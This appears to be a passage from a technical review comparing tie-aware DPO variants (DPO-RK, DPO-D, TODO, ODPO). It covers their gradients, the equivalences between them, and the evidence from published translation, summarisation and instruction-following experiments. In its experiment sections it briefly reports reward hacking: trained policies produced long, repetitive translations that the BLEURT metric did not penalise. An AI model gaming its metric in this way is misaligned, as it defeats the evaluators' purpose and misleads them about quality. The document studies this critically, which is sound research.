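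These identities show how differently the losses treat a split panel and a panel that reports ties. Suppose ten annotators judge one pair. If they split five to five, DPO-D has the same gradient as if all ten had reported a tie. The Davidson model gives the two results different probabilities, but with ν fixed, their log-probabilities differ only by a constant. In DPO-RK, ten ties pull the margin toward zero twice as hard as a five-to-five split, so only DPO-RK treats a reported tie as stronger evidence of equality than a disagreement.

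The losses also have different minima when more annotators choose one response than the other. Suppose three of eight annotators choose the first response, one chooses the second and four report a tie.

| Loss | Margin that minimises the average loss |
|---|---|
| DPO with label 0.5 for ties | 0.51 |
| DPO-RK, ν = 3 | 0.66 |
| DPO-D, ν = 1 | 1.02 |

Chen and colleagues prove that the ideal DPO-D policy multiplies the reference odds by (P₁/P₂)^(1/β), which would make the margin ln 3, or 1.10. They assume that the judges follow the Davidson model with the same ν as the loss. With ν = 1 and odds of three to one, that model predicts 46% ties. The judges here tie 50% of the time, and the extra ties lower the margin to 1.02.

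### DPO-D with ν = 1 is the label 0.5 with half the β

The DPO-D margin in the table is exactly twice the margin for the label 0.5. At ν = 1, S equals (1 + e^(−d/2))², so the win term becomes

−2 log σ(d/2),

and the tie term becomes

−log σ(d/2) − log σ(−d/2) − log 2.

Both are twice the corresponding terms of the weighted DPO loss, evaluated at d/2 instead of d, plus a constant in the tie term. Since d is proportional to β, halving d is the same as halving β. At the setting Chen and colleagues chose, DPO-D is therefore the ordinary DPO loss with the label 0.5 for ties, half the β and twice the scale. For example, the same policy minimizes DPO-D with β = 0.6 and the fractional-label loss with β = 0.3.

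The doubled scale should matter little in practice, because Chen and colleagues trained with RMSProp, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so a constant factor largely cancels. They compared DPO-D with ordinary DPO in which each tied pair had a fixed winner, not with DPO in which each tied pair had the label 0.5. A developer should be able to obtain any advantage they found for DPO-D at ν = 1 without a three-outcome model, by changing the labels and β.

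The equivalence is exact only at ν = 1, since no choice of β exactly reproduces the DPO-D loss at other values of ν. As ν approaches zero, the DPO-D gradients approach those of the label 0.5 at the original β. DPO-RK has no such equivalent at any positive α.

### How strongly a tie restores the margin

In all of these losses, the gradient of a tie with respect to d depends on the difference between the two win probabilities:

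DPO-RK and TODO: P₁ − P₂

DPO-D and the label 0.5: ½(P₁ − P₂).

Like the balanced loss, the tie terms of all these methods therefore have no effect at d = 0 and push any other margin back toward zero. (The tie gradients printed by Chen and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues leave out the factor β that comes from differentiating d with respect to the log-probabilities. Automatic differentiation includes it.)

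| Reward margin d | TODO, α = 0.5 | DPO-RK, ν = 3 | Label 0.5 | DPO-D, ν = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope at d = 0 | 0.470 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.231 | 0.186 | 0.122 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 0.440 | 0.366 | 0.231 | 0.122 |
| 2 | 0.742 | 0.668 | 0.381 | 0.231 |
| 5 | 0.985 | 0.978 | 0.493 | 0.424 |
| Limit for large d | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Near d = 0, the gradient is approximately its slope at zero times d. DPO-RK at ν = 3 therefore pulls a small margin back toward zero three times as strongly as DPO-D at ν = 1, and one and a half times as strongly as the label 0.5. As the margin grows, the DPO-D gradient approaches the same limit as the gradient for the label 0.5, but more slowly.

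In general, the slope is 2ν/(1 + ν)² in the Rao–Kupper model and 1/(4(1 + ν)) in the Davidson model. Both fall as ν rises. With a large ν, the model makes ties likely even between somewhat unequal responses, so a reported tie gives less information about the margin. TODO has a stronger restoring force than DPO-RK because its threshold is smaller.

### Clear pairs and the required margin

The tie parameter also changes training on clear pairs. The size of the win gradient is

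ordinary DPO: P₂

DPO-D: P₂ + ½P(tie)

DPO-RK and TODO: P₂ + P(tie).

When the judge picks a winner, DPO-RK counts all the probability it assigned to a tie as error, and DPO-D counts half. The gradients below are negative, so minimizing the loss increases d.

| Reward margin d | Ordinary DPO | TODO, α = 0.5 | DPO-RK, ν = 3 | DPO-D, ν = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.881 | −0.924 | −0.957 | −0.731 |
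| 0 | −0.500 | −0.622 | −0.750 | −0.500 |
| 2 | −0.119 | −0.182 | −0.289 | −0.269 |
| 5 | −0.007 | −0.011 | −0.020 | −0.076 |

The Rao–Kupper gradient, −σ(α − d), is the ordinary DPO gradient shifted to the right by α. The gradient is −0.5 at d = 0 in ordinary DPO and at d = 1.10 in DPO-RK with ν = 3. The threshold therefore acts like a required margin, since a clear pair has to reach d + α before its gradient is as small as ordinary DPO's at d. The requirement is soft because the loss has no jump at the threshold and keeps falling beyond it.

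The Davidson gradient, by contrast, starts at −0.5 for every ν and approaches zero slowly as d grows, because the predicted probability of a tie shrinks only as fast as e^(−d/2). At d = 5, DPO-D's gradient on a clear pair is about eleven times as large as ordinary DPO's.

Guo and colleagues argue that the larger weight on clear pairs reduces noise from narrow reward margins, and suggest that this helps TODO even on datasets without ties. But the larger weight applies to every pair marked as clear, including those where the annotator picked the wrong winner. On those pairs, TODO pushes harder toward the wrong response than DPO does, whatever the margin, so the benefit depends on most of the labels being right.

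### The link to DPO with an offset

A required margin also appears in a method with no tie outcome. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, proposed a variant called ODPO for data that show how much better the winner was. Its loss is

−log σ(d − Δ),

where the offset Δ is an increasing function of the difference between the two responses' quality scores, multiplied by a constant that the developer chooses. With a constant of zero, ODPO is ordinary DPO. The scores may come from a classifier, as in an experiment on writing positive film reviews, or from human ratings, as in one on summaries.

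Amini and colleagues derive the ODPO loss by adding random noise to each response's reward. When the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, the difference between the two noise terms is logistic, so the gap between the noisy rewards exceeds Δ with probability σ(d − Δ). The same calculation gives the Rao–Kupper win probability, with Δ in place of α. Chen and colleagues note that ODPO with a fixed offset agrees with DPO-RK on clear pairs but does not extend to ties.

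In ODPO, though, the offset normally varies from pair to pair. If Δ is the difference in score, a pair scored 9 and 7 has an offset of 2 and an initial gradient of −0.881, while a pair scored 8.5 and 8.5 has an offset of zero and an initial gradient of −0.5. A tied pair therefore has a weaker effect on the model than a clear one, but it still trains the model to prefer whichever response is labeled the winner.

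Guo and colleagues suggest extending ODPO to ties by replacing α with Δ in TODO's tie term. If Δ comes from the scores and two tied responses have equal scores, Δ is zero. The numerator e^(2Δ) − 1 is then also zero, and the loss is infinite at every margin. A developer could drop the constant numerator, which leaves twice the balanced loss, or give ties a separate positive threshold.

The offset also has a different meaning in the two methods. In the Rao–Kupper model, the probability left over after a win for the first response is the probability of a tie or a win for the second. ODPO does not divide this remainder into outcomes. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, describe their margin losses as "margin-exceedance surrogates, not normalized ordinal likelihoods". They explain that an exact model of graded verdicts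 also needs boundaries between the grades and an account of ties or of how pairs were selected.

When a developer uses TODO or DPO-RK on a dataset from which ties have been removed, the probability that the first response wins in a remaining pair is P₁/(P₁ + P₂) rather than P₁. At d = 4 and ν = 3, the DPO-RK win gradient is about eight times as large as the gradient of a loss based on this conditional probability. Most of the DPO-RK gradient at that margin comes from reducing the probability of ties, which the dataset can't contain. On such data, the loss works as DPO with a fixed offset, and the tie model no longer justifies the offset's size.

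### Choosing the tie parameter

Chen and colleagues report that their assumed tie rate of 50% between equal responses worked well without tuning. But that rate doesn't describe their translation data, where the procedure always marks the closest pair as a tie. With ν = 3 or ν = 1, the predicted tie probability can't exceed 0.5, so the loss on a tied pair can't fall below log 2. This ceiling doesn't change the target margin, which is zero for any ν, but it affects the strength of the gradients and the range of margins that the model classifies as ties.

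Guo and colleagues instead tried to balance the two terms at the start of training. They simulated small initial margins and required a tie loss of at most 1.5 and a win loss of at most 1.0. At d = 0, these limits allow only values of α between about 0.45 and 0.54, which nearly determines the choice of α = 0.5. But the tie loss includes the constant −log(ν² − 1), which doesn't affect training when α is fixed. At d = 0, the tie loss is 1.41 for TODO and 0.69 for DPO-RK, although TODO has the stronger restoring force. A limit on the tie loss is therefore a poor guide to how ties will influence the policy.

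They also tried values of α from 0.1 to 1.2, training the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and on Chatbot Arena data. The table gives the UltraFeedback results. Accuracy is measured on 1,500 clear pairs. MT Bench is a set of open-ended questions, and GPT-4o scored the answers out of ten.

| α | Accuracy, no ties in training | Accuracy, 20% ties | MT Bench, 20% ties |
|---|---|---|---|
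| 0.1 | 77.20% | 76.40% | 5.96 |
| 0.2 | 77.67% | 76.40% | 5.94 |
| 0.5 | 77.33% | 76.87% | 5.91 |
| 0.8 | Diverged | 75.47% | 5.81 |
| 1.2 | Diverged | 75.33% | 5.41 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that performance is insensitive to α between 0.1 and 0.8. This is fair for the smaller values, since the accuracy differences are below the standard error of about one percentage point. The conclusion seems less well supported at the upper end, because training without ties diverged at α = 0.8.

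Guo and colleagues give theoretical reasons for avoiding very large and very small values of α, but neither reason fits the loss. They warn that a large α causes vanishing gradients, whereas the size of the win gradient, σ(α − d), grows with α. They also warn against an α too close to zero because the weight of tied data is proportional to e^(2α). That quantity only changes the tie loss by an additive constant, which has no effect on the gradient, and the slope that pulls d back toward zero is greatest as α approaches zero. At α = 0.1, TODO is close to ordinary DPO with each tie entered in both orders at full weight, and it does about as well as at α = 0.5. Guo and colleagues give 0.5 as their setting, but the TODO scores in their Mistral-7B comparison with other methods match their results for α = 0.1.

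TODO with α = 0.5 also never predicts a tie as the most likely outcome, because its ν of 1.65 is below the Rao–Kupper cut-off of 2 (α = 0.69). Even at d = 0, it gives each response a 37.8% chance of winning and a tie only 24.5%. The policy still learns from tied pairs at α = 0.5, because training uses only the gradient. To detect ties with the trained policy, a developer would need a separate rule, such as calling a pair tied when |d| is below some value.

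Because of this property, some of the drop in accuracy at large α may come from a stricter test. Guo and colleagues count a prediction as correct when a win for the preferred response is the most likely of the three outcomes. For α up to 0.69, that only requires a positive margin, as in ordinary DPO, but the margin must exceed 0.28 at α = 0.8 and 1.00 at α = 1.2. MT Bench scores don't depend on this rule, and their fall from 5.91 to 5.41 suggests that the responses got worse too.

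A third approach is to estimate ν from data. Chen and colleagues point out that this requires known preference and tie probabilities, and that they knew of no substantial preference dataset with annotated ties. One practical way to get such data would be to mix pairs known to be equal, such as paraphrases checked by an expert, into the annotators' ordinary work. If annotators call 30% of these pairs tied, then ν = 1.86 (α = 0.62) for DPO-RK and ν = 0.43 for DPO-D.

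Learning ν together with the policy is riskier. At the start every margin is zero, so the best-fitting tie probability is the share of ties in the dataset. Later, a flexible policy can keep the training ties near d = 0 while increasing the margins of the clear pairs. Raising ν then improves the fit to the ties, and raising the margins further restores the fit to the clear pairs, so both can grow without limit. A developer can avoid this by estimating ν on held-out pairs. When ν is learned, the constant in the tie term must stay in the loss because it depends on ν, though not on the policy.

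### The tie parameter depends on β

To reach the threshold α, the policy must change the log-odds between two responses by α/β. Guo and colleagues used β = 0.01, while Chen and colleagues tried values from 0.04 to 1.2 for DPO-RK.

| Method | α | β | Change in log-odds needed to reach α |
|---|---|---|---|
| TODO | 0.5 | 0.01 | 50 |
| DPO-RK | 1.10 | 0.1 | 11.0 |
| DPO-RK | 1.10 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

TODO has the smaller α but requires a much larger change in the policy, so α alone is a poor indicator of how much a tie-aware loss requires the policy to change. With two responses of 200 tokens each, a change of 50 means that every token of the winner becomes about 13% more probable and every token of the loser about 12% less.

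A small β also delays the effect of ties. Suppose other pairs have shifted the log-odds between two tied responses by 10. In TODO with β = 0.01, the margin is then 0.1, and the tie's gradient, which reduces the margin, is 7.5% as large as the gradient from a new clear pair. In DPO-RK with β = 0.1, the margin is 1 and the tie's gradient is 49% as large as a new clear pair's.

A developer who tunes β has to decide whether α should change with it. Khorasani and colleagues analyse a similar choice in methods that divide by an uncertainty scale q, which varies with the prompt. They compare two formulas:

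d/q − margin

(d − margin)/q.

In the first formula, a larger q raises the reward margin the policy must reach. This corresponds to lowering β with α fixed, since the policy then has to move further to reach the threshold. In the second formula, q controls how sharply the loss changes around the required margin but leaves the margin itself unchanged. This corresponds to lowering α and β by the same factor. Only the second formula isolates the effect of a softer loss from that of a threshold that is harder to reach.

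Response length also matters, because a response's log-probability ratio is a sum over its tokens. At α = 1.10 and β = 0.1, two 100-token responses can reach the threshold if each token in the winning response becomes about 6% more probable and each token in the losing response about 5% less. Two 10-token responses would need changes of about +73% and −42%. In one version of their method, Khorasani and colleagues account for length by dividing each response's log-probability ratio by its number of tokens before subtracting the margin. Their method does not include ties, but with the same division, a tie threshold would require the same average change per token in short and long responses. β would also need a new value, since a per-token average is much smaller than a sum.

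## Experiments comparing tie-aware losses with DPO

A tie-aware loss keeps the margins of tied pairs near zero, but that doesn't guarantee better text. Chen and colleagues tested DPO-RK and DPO-D on translation and summarisation, and Guo and colleagues tested TODO on general instruction-following. Both groups compared their methods with ordinary DPO trained on the same ties, with one response in each pair fixed as the winner. Neither group reports a separate DPO baseline with the ties labelled 0.5, but the DPO-D runs can serve as one, since DPO-D with ν = 1 is equivalent to DPO with those labels at half the β.

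### Translation and summarisation

For translation, Chen and colleagues started from BLOOMZ-mt-7b, a multilingual model with 7 billion parameters. They built about 16,000 clear and tied pairs for Chinese to English but only about 800 for French to English. Adding the ties doubled the size of each training set.

The summarisation experiments used Pythia-2.8B, trained on TL;DR. An earlier DPO model had identified about 14,000 pairs in the dataset, or 15.3%, as ties. Training on clear pairs only therefore excludes these ties, while training with ties uses the whole dataset.

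The experiments ran every method at many values of β and measured text quality and KL divergence from the reference policy for each run. The main measure of translation quality was BLEURT, which was also used to select the training pairs. The results also include COMET, another learned metric, and BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a human translation. For summaries, a model called PairRM compared each of 256 outputs with a human-written summary of the same post.

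The table gives the best score for each method at any β.

| Task | Starting model | DPO, clear pairs only | DPO, ties with a fixed winner | DPO-RK | DPO-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English (BLEURT) | 61.6 | 67.1 | 66.6 | 67.1 | 67.1 |
| French to English (BLEURT) | 74.8 | 76.5 | 76.4 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| TL;DR (win rate) | 37.5% | 71.5% | 69.5% | 68.0% | 71.5% |

The first row leaves out one run, at β = 0.1, in which DPO on clear pairs reached a BLEURT of 67.7, the highest of all, with translations three times as long as the human ones. Its COMET score was 70.2, well below the starting model's 77.9. Chen and colleagues call this reward hacking, since the policy had learned to write long, repetitive text that BLEURT does not penalise.

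They conclude that adding ties to ordinary DPO harms performance. With the best β for each method, the harm is small: half a point out of a gain of 5.5 in Chinese, a tenth of a point in French, and five summaries out of 256. The tie-aware losses mostly avoid this harm, but on these tasks they don't clearly beat dropping the ties. On COMET, which wasn't used to choose the Chinese pairs, DPO on clear pairs scores best, at 81.3 against 81.1 for both tie-aware losses.

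### The same β with a different label

Because of the equivalence at ν = 1, a DPO-D run at β = 0.4 is equivalent to a run of the ordinary loss at β = 0.2 with every tie labelled 0.5. Five of the Chinese runs have counterparts at the same β, so the runs in each row below differ only in how they treat ties. Each cell gives the BLEURT score, with the KL divergence in brackets.

| β in the ordinary loss | Ties dropped | Ties with a fixed winner | Ties labelled 0.5 |
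|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67.7 (174.1) | 66.0 (51.3) | 66.6 (42.7) |
| 0.2 | 66.2 (68.1) | 66.6 (36.4) | 67.1 (17.0) |
| 0.3 | 66.4 (62.9) | 66.6 (26.2) | 66.9 (26.9) |
| 0.4 | 66.4 (56.0) | 66.6 (18.2) | 67.1 (13.3) |
| 0.5 | 66.5 (51.0) | 66.4 (15.5) | 67.0 (10.1) |

The label 0.5 scores higher than a fixed winner in every row, by 0.3 to 0.6 points, and by 0.5 to 0.9 on COMET. These differences are small and come from single runs (every experiment used random seed 0), but they all favor the 0.5 label and are the cleanest evidence in either group's results that naming an arbitrary winner does harm.

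They also suggest that the three-outcome model isn't what helps. DPO-RK, which has no fractional-label equivalent, only matches DPO-D's best BLEURT and COMET scores.

### Quality at a given distance from the reference policy

The main benefit Chen and colleagues claim for the tie-aware losses is regularisation. They report that DPO-RK and DPO-D match DPO on clear pairs at a smaller KL divergence and outperform it at the same KL divergence.

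The Chinese results support the first claim, at least for the values of β tested. DPO on clear pairs reached a BLEURT of 67.1 at a KL divergence of about 29 to 32, while DPO-RK reached it at 11.7 and DPO-D at 13.3. The second claim is harder to assess, because no clear-pair run ended with a KL divergence below 29. The largest β in those runs was 1.55, where the KL divergence was still falling and BLEURT had not started to drop. A run at β = 3 might have reached a KL divergence of 15 with the same BLEURT.

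Where the ranges overlap, neither approach is consistently ahead. Near a KL divergence of 29, DPO-RK scored 66.9 and DPO on clear pairs scored 67.1. Near 50, the scores were 66.9 and 66.5, respectively.

The summarisation runs cover a wider range and provide stronger evidence. The table groups runs with similar KL divergences, shown in brackets after the win rates.

| KL divergence | DPO, clear pairs only | DPO, ties with a fixed winner | DPO-RK | DPO-D |
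|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 4 | 57.8% (3.8) | 58.6% (4.5) | 61.7% (4.3) | – |
| 6 to 8 | 59.0% (5.8) | 57.8% (7.6) | 65.6% (6.2) | 64.8% (6.8) |
| 10 to 12 | 63.7% (10.0) | – | 68.0% (12.5) | 67.2% (9.9) |
| 17 to 27 | 62.5% (26.8) | 57.4% (17.2) | 67.6% (22.2) | 68.8% (22.5) |
| 54 to 63 | 71.5% (57.1) | – | 67.2% (62.6) | 71.5% (54.1) |

With 256 comparisons, each win rate has a standard error of about three points, so a single gap of four to seven points is weak evidence. But the tie-aware losses lead in each of the first four rows. That is more persuasive, although all the runs share the same 256 posts. The lead is gone by the last row. For a developer who cares about the win rate but not about distance from the reference policy, dropping the ties works just as well.

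For summaries, the ordinary loss with β = 0.1 gives a win rate of 62.5% when ties are dropped, 57.4% when they are given a fixed winner and 66.0% when they are labelled 0.5. But labelling ties 0.5 also moves the policy further from the reference than dropping them does (a KL divergence of 39.2 against 26.8), which may explain some of the higher win rate. Compared with dropping ties, the label 0.5 gives a win rate 1.2 points higher at β = 0.05 and 3.1 points lower at β = 0.025.

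PairRM is a reasonable but imperfect substitute for a stronger judge. Chen and colleagues checked it against GPT-4 on eight sets of summaries, and the two mostly ranked them in the same order. PairRM gave higher scores, such as 55.5% for one DPO model that GPT-4 scored at 50.4%. Their table of summarisation results doesn't report length, so it can't show whether longer summaries account for part of the gains.

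### Long translations at a small KL divergence

Length explains part of the result in the French experiment. At β = 1.2, ordinary DPO with fixed winners had a KL divergence of only 8.5, the highest BLEU score of any run (39.1) and a COMET score equal to the best (86.5). Fixed winners did little harm here, and they left the policy closer to the reference than either tie-aware loss did.

DPO-RK became more long-winded as β rose above 0.3.

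| DPO-RK, French to English | KL divergence | Length relative to the human translation | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.3 | 15.5 | 1.10 | 36.1 | 86.1 | 76.5 |
| β = 0.7 | 10.9 | 1.20 | 31.3 | 85.8 | 76.5 |
| β = 1.0 | 11.6 | 1.50 | 26.1 | 85.1 | 76.3 |
| β = 1.2 | 11.8 | 1.57 | 24.4 | 84.8 | 76.3 |

BLEURT barely changes down the table, while BLEU falls by a third. Chen and colleagues identify reward hacking by a length ratio above 1.5 and a COMET score below the starting model's 85.4. The run in the last row meets both conditions. They also describe a large KL divergence as a good indicator of reward hacking and recommend a larger β or tie-aware training as a remedy, but this run had a small KL divergence and already used a large β and tie-aware training. One DPO-D run, at β = 0.5, produced much longer translations, 4.35 times the length of the human ones.

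These results may be due to chance in training, since there were so few French training pairs and only one run per setting. Still, they show that a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee good text, and that scores from the metric used to build the training pairs need to be checked with another metric.

### Margins on new pairs

To see whether the policies could separate clear pairs from ties in unseen data, Chen and colleagues built 3,980 new pairs of each kind from another Chinese test set. They calculated each pair's reward margin and classified the pair by its most likely outcome. That outcome is a tie if the margin is within 0.85 of zero under the Rao–Kupper rule, or within 1.39 under the Davidson rule. Since half the pairs are ties, calling every pair a tie would give 50% accuracy.

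The table gives the results for β = 0.1, with margins as mean ± standard deviation.

| Training | Margin, clear pairs | Margin, tied pairs | Accuracy, Rao–Kupper rule | Accuracy, Davidson rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 | 60.1% | 65.3% |
| DPO, ties with a fixed winner | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 | 67.0% | 71.0% |
| DPO-RK | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 | 73.1% | – |
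| DPO-D | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 | – | 73.8% |

DPO trained only on clear pairs gives tied pairs an average margin near zero, but the individual margins are very large in both directions. At β = 0.1, a margin of 13.2 is a change of 132 in the log-odds. Two translations with nearly the same BLEURT score can therefore end up with very different changes in probability. This drawback of dropping ties doesn't show up in average quality scores.

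Training on ties narrows the spread of the margins even with fixed winners, and narrows it much more with a tie-aware loss. Chen and colleagues describe the margins from all three methods as similar and well behaved. That seems too favorable to training with fixed winners, where the margins vary more on tied pairs (4.8) than on clear ones (3.3). With DPO-RK and DPO-D, the spread on tied pairs is less than half that on clear pairs.

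The accuracy figures are somewhat biased towards the tie-aware losses, because the cut-offs come from the models that those losses assume. A policy trained only on clear pairs has much larger margins, so a cut-off of 0.85 is too strict for it and identifies only 33.1% of ties. Raising the cut-off to 1.39 increases this to 46.3% and lowers accuracy on clear pairs by less than three points. Similarly, ordinary DPO with ties trails DPO-RK by 6.1 points under the Rao–Kupper rule, but DPO-D by only 2.8 under the Davidson rule. Choosing the best cut-off for each policy, or using a measure such as AUROC that needs no cut-off, would give a fairer comparison.

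The task is also easier than the one a developer would face, because few pairs fall between clear and tied. The clear pairs are the best and worst of many translations, and the tied pairs are the two closest in quality.

Classification of pairs as tied or clear got less accurate as β increased. DPO-RK's accuracy under the Rao–Kupper rule fell from 73.1% at β = 0.1 to 64.2% at 0.5 and 58.5% at 1.0, while DPO on clear pairs fell to 50.1%, no better than guessing. Although DPO-RK classified pairs most accurately at β = 0.1, its translations were worse there than at β = 0.5 on both BLEURT and COMET.

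### Conflicting metrics and correct solutions

The version published at NeurIPS 2025 adds two experiments in which the tie-aware losses outperformed DPO rather than matching it. One uses ALMA-R-Preference, a dataset of translation preferences. Chen and colleagues treated a pair as tied when different metrics ranked its translations differently, and trained each method at five values of β from 0.1 to 0.9. Comparing each method's best result, they report that the tie-aware losses beat DPO trained on clear pairs on every metric.

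Unlike the near-ties in the earlier experiments, these ties may involve translations whose scores are far apart on every metric, but the metrics rank them differently. A margin of zero on such pairs discourages the policy from improving its score on one metric at the expense of another. That may be why the gains extend to all the metrics, although they could also come from training on more pairs.

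The other experiment uses GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The starting model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, solves 70.9% of the test problems. Chen and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each training problem, and whenever all eight were correct, they randomly chose two to form a tied pair. After one pass of training, the tie-aware losses again did better than DPO. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the policy preserving more of the correct answers it could already give.

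This is plausible, because a tie between two correct solutions prevents training from favouring one over the other. There is also a simpler explanation. If clear pairs consist of a correct and an incorrect solution, a problem whose eight solutions are all correct can't supply a clear pair, so dropping ties removes the model's easiest problems from training. Adding these problems back might help under any loss that trains the policy to keep solving them, including ordinary fine-tuning on the correct solutions. Comparing the tie-aware losses with such fine-tuning on the same problems would show how much the tie itself contributes.

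In the conference abstract, Chen and colleagues reasonably conclude that including ties "can be beneficial". The benefit is clearer in their results when the tied pairs carry information that the clear pairs lack than when the ties are just the closest pairs in the same samples. Examples of such information are a conflict between metrics and a set of problems the model already solves.

### TODO on UltraFeedback

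Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B, both already fine-tuned on demonstration conversations. Each training set contained 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, of which 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% were ties. Because the total was fixed, every tie replaced a clear pair, so the set with 30% ties had 14,000 clear pairs. A change in performance between training sets can therefore come from the additional ties, the missing clear pairs or both. When training with DPO, they treated the ties as ordinary wins.

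The table gives average scores on six multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, and on the five categories of RewardBench, where a model has to identify the better of two responses.

| Model and share of ties | Six tests, DPO | Six tests, TODO | RewardBench, DPO | RewardBench, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 0% | 66.24 | 71.02 | 71.03 | 73.64 |
| Mistral, 10% | 70.58 | 71.06 | 71.87 | 73.66 |
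| Mistral, 20% | 70.78 | 71.17 | 71.66 | 72.58 |
| Mistral, 30% | 65.57 | 67.37 | 69.23 | 72.53 |
| Llama, 0% | 70.75 | 71.03 | 74.96 | 76.01 |
| Llama, 10% | 70.68 | 70.86 | 74.45 | 76.81 |
| Llama, 20% | 70.42 | 70.98 | 74.95 | 75.97 |
| Llama, 30% | 70.52 | 71.13 | 74.59 | 75.45 |

TODO has the higher average in every comparison, which Guo and colleagues take as evidence that it aligns models better. The consistency is impressive, but the individual results are less convincing. The largest gap on the six tests, almost five points, is for Mistral with no ties. DPO's score then rises by more than four points when ties with arbitrary winners replace 10% of the clear pairs, and falls by more than five between 20% and 30%. The DPO loss gives no reason to expect this pattern. It looks more like instability between runs, and Guo and colleagues report only one result per setting. Apart from Mistral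 at 30%, the remaining gaps on these tests are between 0.2 and 0.6 points.

The six tests also have little to do with preferences. Llama scored 71.06 before any preference training, and only one of its TODO runs scored higher, by 0.07.

RewardBench is more relevant, but almost all of TODO's advantage there comes from one category, which consists of test sets from earlier preference datasets. For Mistral with no ties, the score in this category rises from 49.2 under DPO to 61.1 under TODO. Averaged over the other four categories, TODO scores higher than DPO by 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.1 for Llama when there are no ties. With ties, the difference ranges from −1.8 to +1.5. The mean difference over all four tie shares is −0.2 for Mistral and +0.1 for Llama. TODO may be better at predicting the judgments in older datasets, but these results don't show a general improvement in recognising better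 responses.

### Does TODO help without ties?

When the training data contain no ties, TODO differs from DPO only in its win term, which requires a larger margin. Any real advantage over DPO must then come from that requirement, so it can't be evidence for learning from ties. Guo and colleagues claim such an advantage, which makes a second set of experiments useful. These compare several methods on Mistral-7B, with UltraFeedback and with a dataset of Chatbot Arena votes in 96 languages. Ties judged by humans make up 17% of the arena dataset. The table gives accuracy on 1,500 test pairs from each source.

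| Method | UltraFeedback, no ties | UltraFeedback, 20% ties | Arena, no ties | Arena, 17% ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.40% | 75.00% | 77.47% | 76.33% |
| SimPO | 77.80% | 76.35% | 76.27% | 76.33% |
| TODO, α = 0.1 | 77.20% | 76.40% | 76.80% | 78.47% |
| TODO, α = 0.5 | 77.33% | 76.87% | 77.53% | 77.87% |

Without ties, TODO at α = 0.1 beats DPO by 12 pairs out of 1,500 on UltraFeedback and loses by 10 on the arena data. At α = 0.5, it beats DPO by 14 pairs on UltraFeedback and by one on the arena data. The standard error of each accuracy is about 1.1 percentage points, or 16 pairs, so these differences could easily be noise. SimPO, whose loss also includes a fixed required margin, has the best result without ties on UltraFeedback but does worse than DPO on the arena data.

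The MT Bench results conflict. In the main experiments, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, TODO scored higher than DPO on every training set, and Mistral did best with no ties. In the second set of experiments, with GPT-4o as the judge, DPO scored 5.94 on UltraFeedback without ties, while TODO scored 5.85 at α = 0.1, 5.44 at α = 0.2 and 5.73 at α = 0.5. Changing α from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered the score by 0.41, which equals TODO's largest lead over DPO in these experiments (5.96 to 5.55, on UltraFeedback with 20% ties).

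The inference from the tie-free runs is sound in principle, but there may be no effect to explain. The best evidence for one is the 2.6-point gain for Mistral on RewardBench, which depends on a single category.

### Does TODO learn from the ties?

For TODO at α = 0.1, adding ties lowers accuracy on UltraFeedback from 77.20% to 76.40% and raises it on the arena data from 76.80% to 78.47%. This might be because human ties are informative and equal GPT-4 scores are not. Responses with different strengths can receive equal scores, whereas arena visitors compared the responses directly.

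The results are too unstable to support that conclusion. On the arena data, accuracy rises by 1.67 points at α = 0.1, 0.93 at 0.2 and 0.34 at 0.5, but falls by 0.87 at 0.8. Guo and colleagues use the highest of the four accuracies, 78.47%, in their comparison with other methods. At α = 0.5, their stated setting, ties make a difference of five test pairs on the arena data and seven in the opposite direction on UltraFeedback.

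Comparing DPO and TODO on the same data with ties gives a firmer result. TODO leads by 1.4 to 2.1 points on both datasets and at both values of α in the table. The lead is larger than in the corresponding comparisons without ties, mainly because DPO's accuracy falls by more than a point on both datasets when ties are included as wins. This agrees with the Chinese translation results, in which giving ties a fixed winner did worse than using the label 0.5 at every β. Guo and colleagues did not test the label 0.5, so their results don't show that TODO is better than it. TODO has a stronger restoring force, but so does DPO-RK, which had no visible advantage over DPO-D in translation.

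TODO trained with ties did about as well as DPO trained without them on UltraFeedback (76.40% or 76.87%, against 76.40%) and slightly better on the arena data (78.47% or 77.87%, against 77.47%). It used fewer clear pairs, since 4,000 of the 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs and about 3,400 of the arena pairs were ties. In these experiments, a tie apparently helped training about as much as the clear pair it replaced.

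But developers can rarely exchange ties for clear pairs. Someone who has collected 16,000 clear pairs and 4,000 ties wants to know whether to train on all 20,000 or only the 16,000. Guo and colleagues didn't run DPO on just the 16,000 clear pairs in their arena data. Comparing such a run with one that also included the ties, labelled 0.5, with a few random seeds for each, could show whether it helps to train on ties that people actually reported.

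## Telling tied pairs from wrongly labelled pairs

A tie-aware loss works only if the developer knows which pairs are ties. Most preference datasets store just a winner, so an arbitrary choice between equal responses looks the same as a considered judgment. Some labels on the untied pairs are also wrong, because an annotator misread a response or clicked the wrong button. A developer who wants to correct both problems has to tell them apart, because a tied pair should have a reward margin of zero, while a wrongly labelled pair should have its label reversed.

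### Why one label isn't enough

An annotator who sees no difference between two responses and tosses a coin will label the first response the winner half the time. So will an annotator whose labels are wrong half the time, even when the first response is clearly better.

More generally, let p be the probability that an error-free judge prefers the first response, and let η be the annotator's reliability, the probability that a label is correct. The dataset then names the first response with probability

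pη + (1 − p)(1 − η).

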